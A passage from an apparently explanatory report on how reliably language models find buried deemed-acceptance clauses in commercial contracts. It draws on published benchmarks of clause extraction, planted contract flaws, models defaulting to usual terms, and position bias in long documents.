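Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly reported "no related clause" for only about 14 of the 1,244 clauses, yet its F1 score is lower than that of Qwen3 8B, which did so for about 300. One reason is that Gemini returned text for nearly half of the questions that had no clause to find. A model that answers almost every question with a quotation will seldom report that an existing clause is absent. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, is the extreme case. Its false "no related clause" rate was zero, which Liu and colleagues call impressive for its size, but its F1 was 0.188, and it returned text for roughly five in six of the questions that had no clause.

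Some of these alarms may have been justified. Haque and Singh (2024), in *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT*, checked some of CUAD's contracts by hand and found that the labels often left out relevant text, particularly for termination clauses. If a model correctly quotes a passage the labellers missed, it is counted as a false alarm. Haque and Singh do not say how common such gaps are, but they would have to be very common to explain a false-alarm rate of 48%.

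The other reason is that ContractEval counts a clause as found only if the model's quotation covers the whole labelled passage, while CUAD's original rule required only enough overlap. The shortened quotation of the portal sentence that passed under CUAD's rule would fail under ContractEval's, and the whole paragraph of portal instructions, which failed under CUAD's, would pass. ContractEval's rule suits deemed acceptance better, because only the whole paragraph shows the customer the five-day window.

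In about 350 cases, Gemini returned an answer but did not quote the full passage. Some of those answers probably contained nearly all of the clause, and others may have been about a different subject, so its real miss rate is between 1.1% and 29%. Its quotations had an average overlap of 0.51 with the labelled passages, which could result from many mixtures of exact, partial, overlong and irrelevant quotations.

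Liu and colleagues ran five versions of Qwen3, an open model, with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. Thinking lowered the rate of false denials in all five, including from 24.8% to 11.0% for Qwen3 8B and from 17.4% to 11.7% for the 14-billion-parameter version, but it also lowered F1 in four of them. The thinking models found something to quote more often, but their quotations were less often complete. Compressing Qwen3 8B to half its size in memory raised its rate of false denials from 24.8% to 28.5%, and compressing it to a quarter raised the rate to 30.6%. A firm that compresses a model to run it on a cheaper machine may therefore miss more clauses.

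### The near-zero score on renewal notices

Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 3 12B category by category on CUAD. Both had an F1 score close to zero on Notice Period to Terminate Renewal, the category nearest to deemed acceptance, which was among the worst results in the study. At face value, this means that a model told to look for a renewal notice period almost never finds one.

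Other tests suggest that models could already recognize such a clause in 2023 when they were shown it. On LegalBench's version of the category, which uses short excerpts, Guha and colleagues report scores of 95.9% for GPT-4, 97.7% for GPT-3.5 and 96.4% for the first Claude.

Tekin also tested how well RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, finds clauses, using a version already trained on CUAD. In the same 102 contracts, it found 77.8% of the labelled passages on renewal notices and returned text for only 12.8% of the contracts that had none. It also found 81.2% of the passages on uncapped liability and 92.9% of those on joint ownership of intellectual property, two other categories in which ContractEval's models scored close to zero. Tekin used CUAD's more lenient overlap rule, and he could not rule out that the model had seen the test contracts in training. Even so, GPT-4.1 mini is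 far more capable than RoBERTa, so it should be able to find clauses that RoBERTa could.

Only 16 of the 102 contracts contain a renewal notice period, so the score is unreliable, but the small sample does not explain why it is so low. If GPT-4.1 mini had a 70% chance of quoting each of these clauses in full, which was its average across all categories, its chance of failing on all 16 would be 0.3 to the power of 16, or about four in a billion. False alarms don't explain the low score either. A model that quoted all 16 clauses perfectly but also returned text for each of the other 86 contracts would still have an F1 of about 0.27.

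The most likely cause of the near-zero score is the rule that a quotation must cover the whole labelled passage. The question asks only for the notice period, so a model might quote the sentence with "ninety days" in it and leave out a neighbouring sentence on renewal that the label includes. A clause can also have labels in several places. The test file has 2,643 labelled passages for its 1,244 questions with a clause, an average of more than two each, and a model that quotes only one of them may get no credit. But the same rule applied to governing law, where GPT-4.1 mini scored about 0.9. For the rule to explain the difference, the labels for renewal notices would have to be longer or more scattered. Alternatively, someone may have made a mistake in processing the category. The models' answers would show which explanation is right, but until someone publishes them, the near-zero score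 is weak evidence that models overlook clauses that treat silence as acceptance.

### Newer models

*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) ran a similar search with four models, including the newer GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. It gave each model all 510 CUAD contracts three times and asked about all 41 categories in a single prompt. Its miss rate measures the same thing as ContractEval's false denial rate.

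Gemini 3 Flash missed 4.5% of the clauses present, Qwen3 32B missed 10.8%, GPT-5.2 missed 11.6% and Llama 3.3 70B missed 18.0%. The models that missed fewer clauses raised more false alarms, with rates of 19.1% for Gemini, 13.4% for Qwen, 11.8% for GPT-5.2 and 7.7% for Llama. Most questions had no clause to find, so Llama, with the fewest false alarms, had the highest overall accuracy of the four, 89.0%, despite missing the most clauses. In a separate experiment on 120 of the contracts, Gemma 4 26B missed 15.8%.

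GPT-5.2 missed a larger share of clauses in the 2026 test than GPT-4.1 did in ContractEval, and Gemini 3 Flash missed a larger share than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this does not show that models have become worse. Gemini 3 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper line, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro was a flagship. More importantly, the 2026 test required models to answer 41 questions at once, so they may have given each question less attention than in ContractEval, which asked one at a time. The 2026 test is closer to what happens when a customer asks for a full review in one prompt.

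Miss rates vary widely by kind of clause. Llama missed 18.0% of clauses overall but 52.8% of those that depend on a number, such as caps on liability and minimum purchases. A deemed-acceptance term could be much harder than average for a particular model to find, and the overall rate would not show it.

Models that found a clause also did not always reproduce it correctly. Yadav and Gurugubelli had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare each answer with the label and reject it if any amount, deadline, exception or condition differed. Gemini rejected between 51% and 57% of the clauses that the four models had found. For the group of categories that includes renewal terms and notice periods, it rejected 29% to 35%. No lawyer checked these verdicts, and the rates are probably too high because a strict comparison with imperfect labels will reject some good answers. Qwen's rejected answers often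 left out a condition, while GPT-5.2's often added one that was not in the label. In the supply agreement, an answer without "in writing" would let the customer think that a phone call was enough. An answer that limited the clause to "minor changes" would let the customer think it had a protection that the contract does not give.

No published named-search test seems to cover the models that currently lead Vals AI's LegalBench table, such as Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They may well do better, but *ContractScrub*, a benchmark for the last check of a contract before signature, gives a reason not to assume they are close to perfect. Experienced lawyers wrote its test contracts with errors such as misused definitions and wrong cross-references, and only one of the frontier models tested had an average recall above 60%. Those errors are subtler than the presence or absence of a clause,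 but they can change the meaning of a term the customer relies on, such as "Business Day".

None of these tests has a deemed-acceptance category. The portal sentence is clearly worded, and a user can describe the term precisely as any provision under which the customer accepts something by failing to object, which makes it easier to find. But the example agreement is several times longer than most of the test contracts, and the sentence is in a schedule on a different subject, not under a heading of its own. The 1% to 12% that the proprietary models missed is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for a buried clause of this kind.

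### A hundred contracts

A miss rate of 1.1% sounds small to someone with a single contract. A company with many suppliers has to apply it many times. If a model misses each clause with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of n clauses is:

P(at least one miss) = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

Suppose the company has 1,000 contracts, of which 100 contain a deemed-acceptance term, and that the average rates from the two studies apply.

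| Model | Miss rate | Expected misses in 100 | Chance of at least one | False alarms in the other 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 1.1 | 67% | about 430 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 92% | about 290 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 4.5 | 99% | about 170 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 7.1 | 99.9% | about 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.6 | over 99.9% | about 110 |

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably miss at least one of the 100 terms, and this estimate assumes that every passage it quoted was the right one. To have a 95% chance of catching all 100, a model would need a miss rate of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which is about a twentieth of Gemini's rate.

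False alarms determine how much people still have to read. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, someone would have to read about 530 quotations to confirm 99 real terms, which is still far less than reading 1,000 contracts. There could be far fewer false alarms for a term with distinctive wording. Tekin's RoBERTa model returned text for 45.4% of all questions where the contract had no matching clause, but for only 12.8% of such questions about renewal notices.

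Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because suppliers reuse their standard forms. If all 100 terms come from one supplier's template, a model that overlooks the sentence in one contract will probably overlook it in most of the others. The expected number of misses at Gemini's rate is still 1.1. But in the extreme case, where the model misses either all 100 terms or none, the chance of any miss is 1.1%, compared with 67% if the terms came from 100 different suppliers and the misses were independent.

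## Do models notice an unusual clause when nobody tells them to look for it?

When the prompt named the kind of clause to find, proprietary models missed about 1% to 12% of those present. An open search is closer to asking "Is there anything here I should worry about?" In the published tests closest to that request, models flagged harmless text almost as often as harmful text. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the tests have flaws, but the results show why an open search is harder.

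### What the model has to supply

Without a description of the clause, the model has to compare each passage with what it has learned such contracts normally contain. It must then decide whether a difference is worth reporting, which depends on which party the reader represents. A customer, for example, would need to know about the portal sentence because it is dangerous for them, though convenient for the supplier.

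Differences from the norm are a weak signal because real contracts are full of them. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) notes that drafters often start from a standard template and then change it to suit the deal. A reviewer with the template could compare the two texts, but most customers have only the contract.

The portal sentence might not look unusual to a model. Nearly all German banks used deemed-acceptance terms, so a model trained on large amounts of contract text has probably seen many of them and may pass over another. The sentence is also dangerous partly because it doesn't require the supplier to email the customer or limit what a change notice can change. To flag these omissions, a model needs some idea of the protections a fairer clause would include.

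### Flaws planted in real contracts

To measure open search, researchers need contracts with known problems. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to plant flaws in contracts from CUAD and ContractNLI, producing more than 7,500 altered contracts. There are five types of flaw: ambiguity, omission, misaligned terminology, structural flaws and inconsistency. Each type has two versions, one that conflicts with another part of the contract and one that conflicts with US law. An inconsistency within a contract might be one section that gives the customer 45 days to pay and another that charges late fees after 30.

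The benchmark, CLAUSE, has three tasks. A model must say whether a document contains any discrepancy, classify the flaw as internal or legal, and quote each flawed passage with an explanation. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The yes-or-no task is the best test of unguided search because its prompt names no kind of flaw and allows only a one-word answer.

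Gemini 2.5 Flash appears to be good at noticing unusual clauses without being told to look for them, but it also raises many false alarms. On CUAD contracts with a planted legal ambiguity, such as "shall comply" softened to "should make reasonable efforts to comply", its recall was 91.8%. Its precision was 48.7%, meaning just over half of its flags were false alarms, and its accuracy was 48.1%.

Let s be the share of the test documents that contain a planted flaw, R the recall, P the precision and A the accuracy. The model's errors are the flaws it missed plus its false alarms:

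1 − A = s(1 − R) + sR(1 − P)/P

With the published figures, this becomes 0.519 = s × (0.082 + 0.967), so s is about 0.495. False alarms make up 0.495 × 0.967, or about 48%, of all documents. Since 50.5% of the documents were unaltered, the false-alarm rate among them is about 95%.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues state that they gave the models both original and altered documents, but they don't give the ratio. The calculation suggests that about half the documents were altered for most of the CUAD results, and roughly 30% for ContractNLI.

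Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "yes" to 92% of the altered contracts and 95% of the originals, so its "yes" is no help in telling whether a contract has a planted flaw. A program that always answered "yes" would have had an F1 score of about 66%. Gemini's was 63.7%, the best of the four models on this kind of flaw.

This doesn't prove that the model can't see flaws. The answer key treats every original as flawless, but a long commercial contract may well contain a real discrepancy, which would make "yes" the right answer. Ability alone can't explain some of the other results either. By the same calculation, GPT-4o mini answered "yes" to 48% of the contracts with a legal ambiguity and to 81% of the originals. Llama's accuracy on CUAD contracts with legal structural flaws was 9.2%, although guessing would give about 50%. A model can't be wrong that consistently just by failing to notice flaws. The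 altered documents may have differed from the originals in some other way, such as length or formatting, or the scoring may contain an error.

Some results were better on ContractNLI's agreements, which are much shorter. For structural flaws that conflict with another part of the agreement, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to 94% of the altered documents and about 60% of the originals, so a "yes" was at least some evidence of a problem.

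### Finding the flawed passage

The quotation task is the more useful test because a customer needs to know which sentence is the problem. But it is less open-ended, because the prompt defined the five types of flaw and told the model whether to look for internal or legal ones. A flaw counted as found if the model quoted a passage containing at least one of its sentences.

Even with this help, the models missed more than half of the planted flaws. Averaged over the ten kinds of flaw in the CUAD contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 53%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 57%, Llama 71% and GPT-4o mini 78%. About 80% of the passages that Gemini 2.5 Flash quoted matched no planted flaw.

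Legal structural flaws resemble buried clauses. The contract puts a legally required disclosure in an irrelevant or misleading section, much as the example agreement puts its deemed-acceptance term among portal instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 46% of these flaws and 66% of legal omissions, where the contract lacks a protection that the law requires, so missing text seems harder to notice than misplaced text.

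The researchers also report that adding one worked example to the prompt lowered the miss rate and raised the number of false alarms, especially for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their detailed results, as labelled, show the opposite for those two models. On CUAD, the average miss rate rose from 53% to 58% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 78% to 81% for GPT-4o mini. The share of quoted passages that matched nothing fell from about 80% for both models to 74% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for GPT-4o mini. Either the description or the labels must be wrong, so a customer can't rely on adding an example to catch more clauses.

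It is hard to say whether CLAUSE is easier or harder than a real review. All four models are well behind the best available in October 2026. A machine wrote the flaws, and a second Gemini model filtered them, with instructions to reject any contradiction that was subtle or took legal expertise to identify. The surviving flaws should be easier to spot than a term that a competent drafter has deliberately hidden.

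CLAUSE's bigger limitation for deemed acceptance is that every planted flaw is a contradiction. The portal sentence would contradict clause 14 if that clause required two signatures for every change, but the words "except as the Schedules provide" remove the contradiction without reducing the customer's risk. A model could score perfectly on CLAUSE and still fail to flag a deemed-acceptance term that is valid and consistent with the rest of the contract.

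### The pull of the usual term

A model with a strong sense of what contracts usually say could use it to spot unusual clauses, but it could also assume that a contract contains the usual term when it doesn't. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, measured how strong these expectations are. They hid a negotiated clause in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the clause would have settled, and had six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, choose among four outcomes. The models chose the outcome that matched the hidden clause 88% of the time. They did so 68% of the time when they had only the contract's title, which means that much of their success came from knowing what such contracts usually provide.

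Arbel and Hoffman then redrafted each contract to favour the other side, keeping the questions and possible answers the same. Accuracy fell to 60%. They don't make clear whether the correct answer changed along with the contract. If it did, the models got 40% of the cases wrong. Otherwise, they still chose the original outcome 60% of the time, although the rest of the contract now favoured the other side. Either way, the models adjusted too little, and Arbel and Hoffman call them "excessively obstinate".

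One of the three contracts, between the drinks company Milo's Tea and its bottle supplier CKS Packaging, had a hidden clause related to deemed acceptance. The clause allowed CKS to invoice Milo's for stock it had made because of a forecast and held for more than three months. A buyer that sent an estimate and did nothing further could therefore have to pay for bottles it never ordered.

In 84 of 120 runs, the models correctly predicted that CKS could charge for the bottles. They were then asked what price it could charge. Under the hidden clause, CKS could choose between the current market price and the cost of materials plus storage. The models gave that answer in none of the 84 runs, and in 81 they chose the fixed price in section 1 of the contract. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that this conspicuous figure distracted the models from the special rule for leftover stock.

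A repeat of the experiment used 119 recent commercial contracts. When the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule, the models were right 93.6% of the time. When it reversed the usual rule, they were right 59.8% of the time. The split between the two groups is approximate because a language model sorted the clauses. All six models failed on the same five contracts, whose hidden clauses all reversed a convention. One let a licensee pass its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent. A customer who asked a second or third of these models to check the first would still not have had a correct answer for those five contracts.

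A deemed-acceptance term also reverses a default, since silence ordinarily isn't acceptance. A model that relied on its expectations would tell the customer that no change can take effect unless the customer agrees. The clause was always hidden in the experiment, so the results don't show that models misread such a term when they can see it. But a clause can also be hidden in practice, if the software that selects extracts from a long agreement leaves out the schedule containing it. The model then has to answer from the remaining text, as in the experiment. It is likely to give the usual rule, and the customer may have no sign that anything is missing.

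### Unfavourable terms on shopping websites

The most direct comparison of open and more guided search comes from consumer contracts. Tsai, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them*, collected about 1.9 million terms from 8,979 English-language shopping websites and identified 22 types of unfavourable financial term. They grouped these into four categories:

- purchase and billing, such as a penalty for late payment;
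- what happens after purchase, such as a restocking fee;
- closing or recovering an account, such as the loss of a balance after a year of inactivity;
- legal terms, such as a waiver of the right to join a class action.

One type in the first category is effectively a deemed-acceptance term. In the researchers' example, a free trial automatically becomes a one-year plan for $275.40 unless the customer cancels before the trial ends. The start of the trial is the trigger, the trial period is the response window, cancelling is the permitted objection, and silence commits the customer to a new payment. But the published detection rates combine all 22 types, so they don't show how often models caught this one.

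The researchers tested five models on 245 terms, about half of them unfavourable. A simple prompt asked whether a term was malicious, meaning one-sided, unbalanced, unfair or harmful to users. A longer prompt listed the types of malicious terms to look for. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o flagged 72.6% of the unfavourable terms and 58.6% of the harmless ones. With the list, it flagged 96.6% of the unfavourable terms and 34.4% of the harmless ones. After further training on 244 labelled examples, it flagged 92.1% of the unfavourable terms and 2.3% of the harmless ones.

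GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo have identical simple-prompt figures on all four published measures, which suggests a copying error. But the other three models did about as badly, flagging 72% to 82% of the unfavourable terms and 57% to 74% of the harmless ones. The list raised recall for all five models but also raised the false-alarm rate for three.

Part of GPT-4o's improvement came from being told which terms the researchers wanted flagged, because the longer prompt included the same list of 22 types that people had used to label the test terms. One type is a rule that customers pay for return shipping, which few people would call malicious. A model that didn't flag that rule under the simple prompt applied a different standard of what is normal, and hadn't necessarily misread the term. The same problem arises when a customer asks an AI system whether a contract is "fair" without saying what they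 would object to.

Like LegalBench's tasks, these tests also presented one short text at a time, so they involved no search through a contract.

### When the clause is rare

About half the documents or terms in these tests had a problem, except in the ContractNLI part of CLAUSE. A particular kind of dangerous clause may be much rarer in a company's files, which would lower precision. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 agreements contained a deemed-acceptance term. A reviewer with 90% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate would find 9 of the 10 and raise 198 false alarms, so only about 4% of its 207 alarms would be real.

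The same result follows from a formula that makes reviewers easier to compare:

odds that an alarm is real = odds before the alarm × (recall / false-alarm rate)

Before the review, the odds that a contract contains the term are 1 to 99. Recall divided by the false-alarm rate is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, so an alarm raises the odds to 4.5 to 99, or about 1 to 22. If the ratio were 1, an alarm would not change the odds. The table applies this formula to the measured rates, assuming that one in 100 of the items each reviewer checks has a problem.

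| Reviewer | Recall | False-alarm rate | Ratio | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, CLAUSE legal ambiguities | 91.8% | about 95% | 0.97 | 1% |
| GPT-4o, shopping terms, simple prompt | 72.6% | 58.6% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o, shopping terms, list of types | 96.6% | 34.4% | 2.8 | 2.8% |
| Worked example | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o, shopping terms, further training | 92.1% | 2.3% | 40 | 29% |

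For half of all alarms to be real, recall would have to be 99 times the false-alarm rate. A reviewer with 90% recall would therefore need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%.

Such a low rate may be achievable. Tsai and colleagues ran their trained detector on all 1.9 million terms, and it flagged 10,150. At the 2.3% false-alarm rate from their test, it would have raised about 44,000 false alarms, so its real false-alarm rate on ordinary website text can't have been much above 0.5%. The harmless terms in the test were probably harder to classify than average, or an earlier filtering step had removed most of the ordinary text. Nobody knows what share of the unfavourable terms the detector missed at that scale, because checking would have meant reading the 1.9 million terms.

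Even the reviewer in the worked example would be of some use. It cuts the pile from 1,000 contracts to 207 and misses one of the ten deemed-acceptance terms, but someone would have to read all 207 carefully, even though 22 out of every 23 contain no such term. For a customer with a single contract, an alarm raises the chance that it contains a deemed-acceptance term from 1% to about 4%, and no alarm lowers it to about one in 800. The one-in-800 figure depends on the 90% recall, which none of the open searches described here achieved with a false-alarm rate as low as 20%.

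## Does it matter where in a long document the clause sits?

The miss rates in the earlier tests are averages over clauses in every part of a contract. If models use some parts of a long text less well than others, a supplier could hide the portal sentence by choosing where to put it. In a 2023 test, moving a passage within the input could change a model's accuracy by 22 percentage points. In a similar test from October 2026, the difference for GPT-5.2 was about two points. But the 2026 test used short inputs, and the results for inputs as long as the example agreement come from older models.

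### The original experiment

The idea that models neglect the middle comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave six models a question someone had typed into Google, along with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens each. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were on related subjects. The researchers moved only the passage with the answer, so any change in accuracy came from its position.

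The table shows the accuracy of three of the models with 20 passages, about 2,950 tokens in all.

| Passage with the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | MPT-30B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% | 53.7% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% | 51.8% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% | 52.2% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.7% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% | 56.3% |
| No passages at all | 56.1% | 48.3% | 31.5% |

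GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly without any passages, using what it had learned in training. It did slightly worse when it was given passages and the answer was in the tenth. A model reviewing a private contract can't use its training to make up for a missed clause, because that training can only indicate what such contracts usually contain.

The other two models in the table had a much smaller dip. Claude-1.3's scores at its best and worst positions were 4.2 points apart, and it did better with the passages than without them wherever the answer was. So even in 2023, how much a bad position lowered the score depended heavily on the model.

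The schedule in the example is near the back of the agreement, but only the very end had much of an advantage. With 30 passages, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a larger context window scored 63.7% when the answer was in the last passage and 54.9% when it was in the 25th, which corresponds to page 100 of 120. Its lowest score was 50.5%.

In a second experiment, which required no understanding of language, the model received a list of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers (about 15,000 tokens) and had to return the partner of a given identifier. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect, but the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with the larger context window got only 45.6% right when the pair was in the worst position for that model.

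### Why position might matter

Most language models are transformers, which process text with a mechanism called attention. For each token, the model computes weights that add up to one and determine how much it draws on each available token.

In most current models, attention is causal, which means that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The first token of an 80,000-token agreement can therefore influence 79,999 later ones, while a token in the middle can influence only about 40,000. Models have many layers of attention, so early text has far more indirect routes to the final answer than later text does. The last tokens have few indirect routes but come right before the answer, while text in the middle has neither advantage.

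*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that the resulting U-shape is inevitable in deep transformers of this kind. It also reports that the dip in the middle became relatively deeper over the first 100 steps of training. The paper analyses how strongly each position influences the output, not how many questions a model answers correctly, and it leaves open whether suitable training could close the gap.

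The first few tokens also attract attention for a reason unrelated to their meaning. Attention weights have to add up to one, so even when nothing in the text is relevant, the weight must go somewhere, and much of it goes to the start. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) lists these "attention sinks" among the findings that help explain the bias.

When the question comes last, causal attention also means that the model processes the whole contract before it reaches the question. Liu and colleagues tested this by putting the question both before and after the text. The larger-window GPT-3.5-Turbo then found every identifier in the list of 300 pairs, but the change made little difference to the Wikipedia results. They also tested Flan-UL2, a model whose first stage can use the text both before and after each word. Its accuracy differed by only 1.9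 points between the best and worst positions on inputs no longer than those in its training, but the U-shape appeared on longer ones. Causal attention is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

Position encodings, which tell a model the order of the tokens, may contribute too. Some of them weaken the links between distant tokens. ALiBi, the encoding in MPT-30B-Instruct, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

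attention score = match between the two tokens − m × distance

The weight is proportional to e raised to this score. If m is 1/256, a token 1,000 places back gets about 2% of the weight of an adjacent token that matches equally well. This should favour text near the end, and MPT-30B-Instruct did score highest on the last passage. LongChat-13B, which uses a different encoding, scored 68.6% on the first passage and 55.0% on the last. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the encoding.

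The third possible cause is training data. Developers train models to follow instructions with examples that commonly put the instruction first, which could teach a model to favour the start. But MPT-30B had a larger gap between positions without this training (nearly 10 points) than with it (about 4), so instruction training can't be the main cause, at least in that model.

### Longer inputs and newer models

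In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens, longer than the whole example agreement, and put the answer at six evenly spaced depths. The models generally did best with text near the end and had trouble with the middle and earlier parts. In long inputs they often did better when the answer was in the middle than at the start, although some, such as Llama 3.2, still tended to favour the beginning. A supplier who moved a clause from page 1 to page 60 because of the 2023 result could have made it easier for these models to find.

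*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) may explain the difference. It reports that the U-shape fades once the input fills more than half of the context window, after which accuracy depends increasingly on how close the text is to the end. The example agreement would fill about 63% of a 128,000-token window, 40% of a 200,000-token window and 8% of a million-token window. If the pattern holds, a model would be more likely to miss a clause on the first page with the smallest window than with the other two.

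The 2023 data contain an exception. Twenty passages filled about 72% of the standard GPT-3.5-Turbo's context window and 18% of the larger version's, yet the two versions' scores differed by at most 0.3 points at any position. A model's advertised window size therefore doesn't always predict how its scores change with position.

Position may also matter less in practice than in these experiments. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cuconasu and others, which found only a marginal effect in realistic systems that search for passages and pass them to a model. These systems sometimes put a misleading passage in a favoured position instead of the right one, so the advantage partly cancels out.

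The most direct update of the 2023 experiment is from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They again used 20 documents and put the answer in the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. For each model, they report the difference between its best and worst positions:

| Model | Gap in English |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 points |
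| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 points |

Most models' scores still formed a slight U-shape, but the gaps were far smaller than GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22 points. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions in every 500. The measure subtracts the worst of five scores from the best, so random variation alone would usually produce a gap above zero. The real effect of position on GPT-5.2 may therefore be even smaller. The scores of DeepSeek's models varied less with position when the models reasoned at length before answering. The gaps were often larger in other languages, reaching 9.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B in Spanish and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

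The new test was easier than the original in that its other 19 documents were random instead of related to the question. That probably doesn't fully explain the smaller gaps, since Liu and colleagues also tried random documents and still found the U-shape. The bigger limitation is that 20 short documents are a small fraction of 80,000 tokens. The new test used newer models on short inputs, while HELMET used older models on long ones, so neither shows how a 2026 model handles text on page 60 of the example agreement.

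Developers' own test results may not settle this either. Yen and colleagues found that developers mostly reported "needle in a haystack" tests, in which a model must recall one out-of-place sentence from a long run of unrelated essays. GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B both scored 100% on this test at 128,000 tokens, but scores on it poorly predicted which models did well on realistic tasks. The portal sentence is also harder to pick out than such a needle because the text around it is similar.

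### One term in three places

So far the clause has been a single sentence with a single position. A supplier could instead divide it:

- the definitions, on page 4: "'Objection Period' means five Business Days from posting";
- the notices clause, on page 60: "A notice that the recipient has not disputed in writing within the Objection Period is agreed";
- the schedule, on page 105: "The Supplier may post Change Notices to the Portal."

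Each sentence looks routine, and the customer must combine all three to learn that its silence will bind it to a change. If a model had a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it would find all three about 73% of the time, and would still have to connect them.

Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, tested this kind of problem with questions that require two, three or four documents. An invented example is "In which country was the director of this film born?", where one document names the director and another gives the birthplace. They gave the models 20 documents per question, with the necessary ones either next to each other or separated by unrelated ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-7B were generally more accurate when the necessary documents were adjacent. The number of documents stayed the same, so total length can't explain the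 difference.

The researchers could test only nine of the 190 possible arrangements for questions with two documents, and nine of 4,845 for questions with four, so it is hard to separate the effect of distance from the effect of each document's own position. Asking the models to reason step by step usually improved their accuracy, but the differences between positions remained. Summarizing the documents reduced those differences but made GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-7B less accurate overall, probably because the summaries left out necessary facts. A contract summary could similarly easily omit the words "in writing" from the notices clause.

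The definition and the schedule in the example are about 100 pages apart, or roughly 50,000 words. The distances in Baker and colleagues' study were much shorter, because their documents averaged between 45 and 85 words, so 20 of them together had at most about 1,700 words. The models in the study are also old, and newer ones may connect distant passages much better.

Contracts have an advantage over these questions because their defined terms mark which passages are connected. "Objection Period" is written the same way on page 4 and page 60, so a model can link the two by matching identical words, much as Claude-1.3 matched identifiers almost perfectly in 2023. The link between the notices clause and the schedule is weaker. The clause refers to "a notice" and the schedule to "Change Notices", so the model has to recognise that a Change Notice is a notice. A drafter who wanted to make the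 buried term hard to piece together would avoid defined terms, but the vaguer wording would also make it easier for the customer to dispute its meaning.

### What a supplier gains by choosing the middle

A supplier gains little by putting the clause in the middle of a contract, and can't rely on even that gain. If the two-point gap carried over to contracts, a model that missed 5 of 100 deemed-acceptance terms in the best position would miss 7 in the worst. Those two extra misses could be expensive for a customer, but to exploit the gap, the supplier would have to know which position was worst for the customer's model. In the tests described here, it was sometimes the middle and sometimes the start.

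The supplier also controls where the clause sits in the contract, but not what else the customer puts in the prompt. Pasting 80,000 tokens of emails after the agreement moves its last page to the middle of the input, while pasting them before the agreement moves its first page there. Review software that extracts passages may put them in a different order. Splitting the term is a better way to hide it, because the pieces stay separate unless the customer's software brings them together.

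### What one failed test shows

A customer might test a model by inserting the portal sentence on page 60 of an old contract and asking for a review. A miss would show that the model can overlook this sentence with this prompt, but not that the sentence's position in the middle caused the miss. The model might miss 10% of such sentences whether they are on page 1 or page 60.

To blame the position, the customer would have to compare miss rates at two positions over many contracts. A standard formula gives the approximate number of contracts needed at each position for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level:

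n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true miss rates at the two positions. If they are 10% and 30%, the customer needs about 59 contracts at each position. If they are 10% and 12%, which is closer to the gap Li and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2, the customer needs about 3,800 at each. Using the same contracts at both positions would reduce these numbers, but few customers could run a test large enough to detect a two-point difference.

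A smaller experiment can still help explain a particular failure. The customer can move the missed sentence to page 1, keep the rest of the contract and the prompt the same, and run the review several times at each position. If the model keeps missing it on page 1, the wording or the prompt is a more likely cause than the position.

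## What does flooding a document with extra text do to detection?

A supplier can also hide the portal sentence by adding text around it, such as more schedules, longer definitions or hundreds of routine notices. This flooding might harm a review because a longer input is harder for a model to process, whatever it contains, or because it includes competing text that resembles the clause and draws the model away from it. If length is the cause, three hundred delivery reports would do as much harm as three hundred near-copies of the clause.

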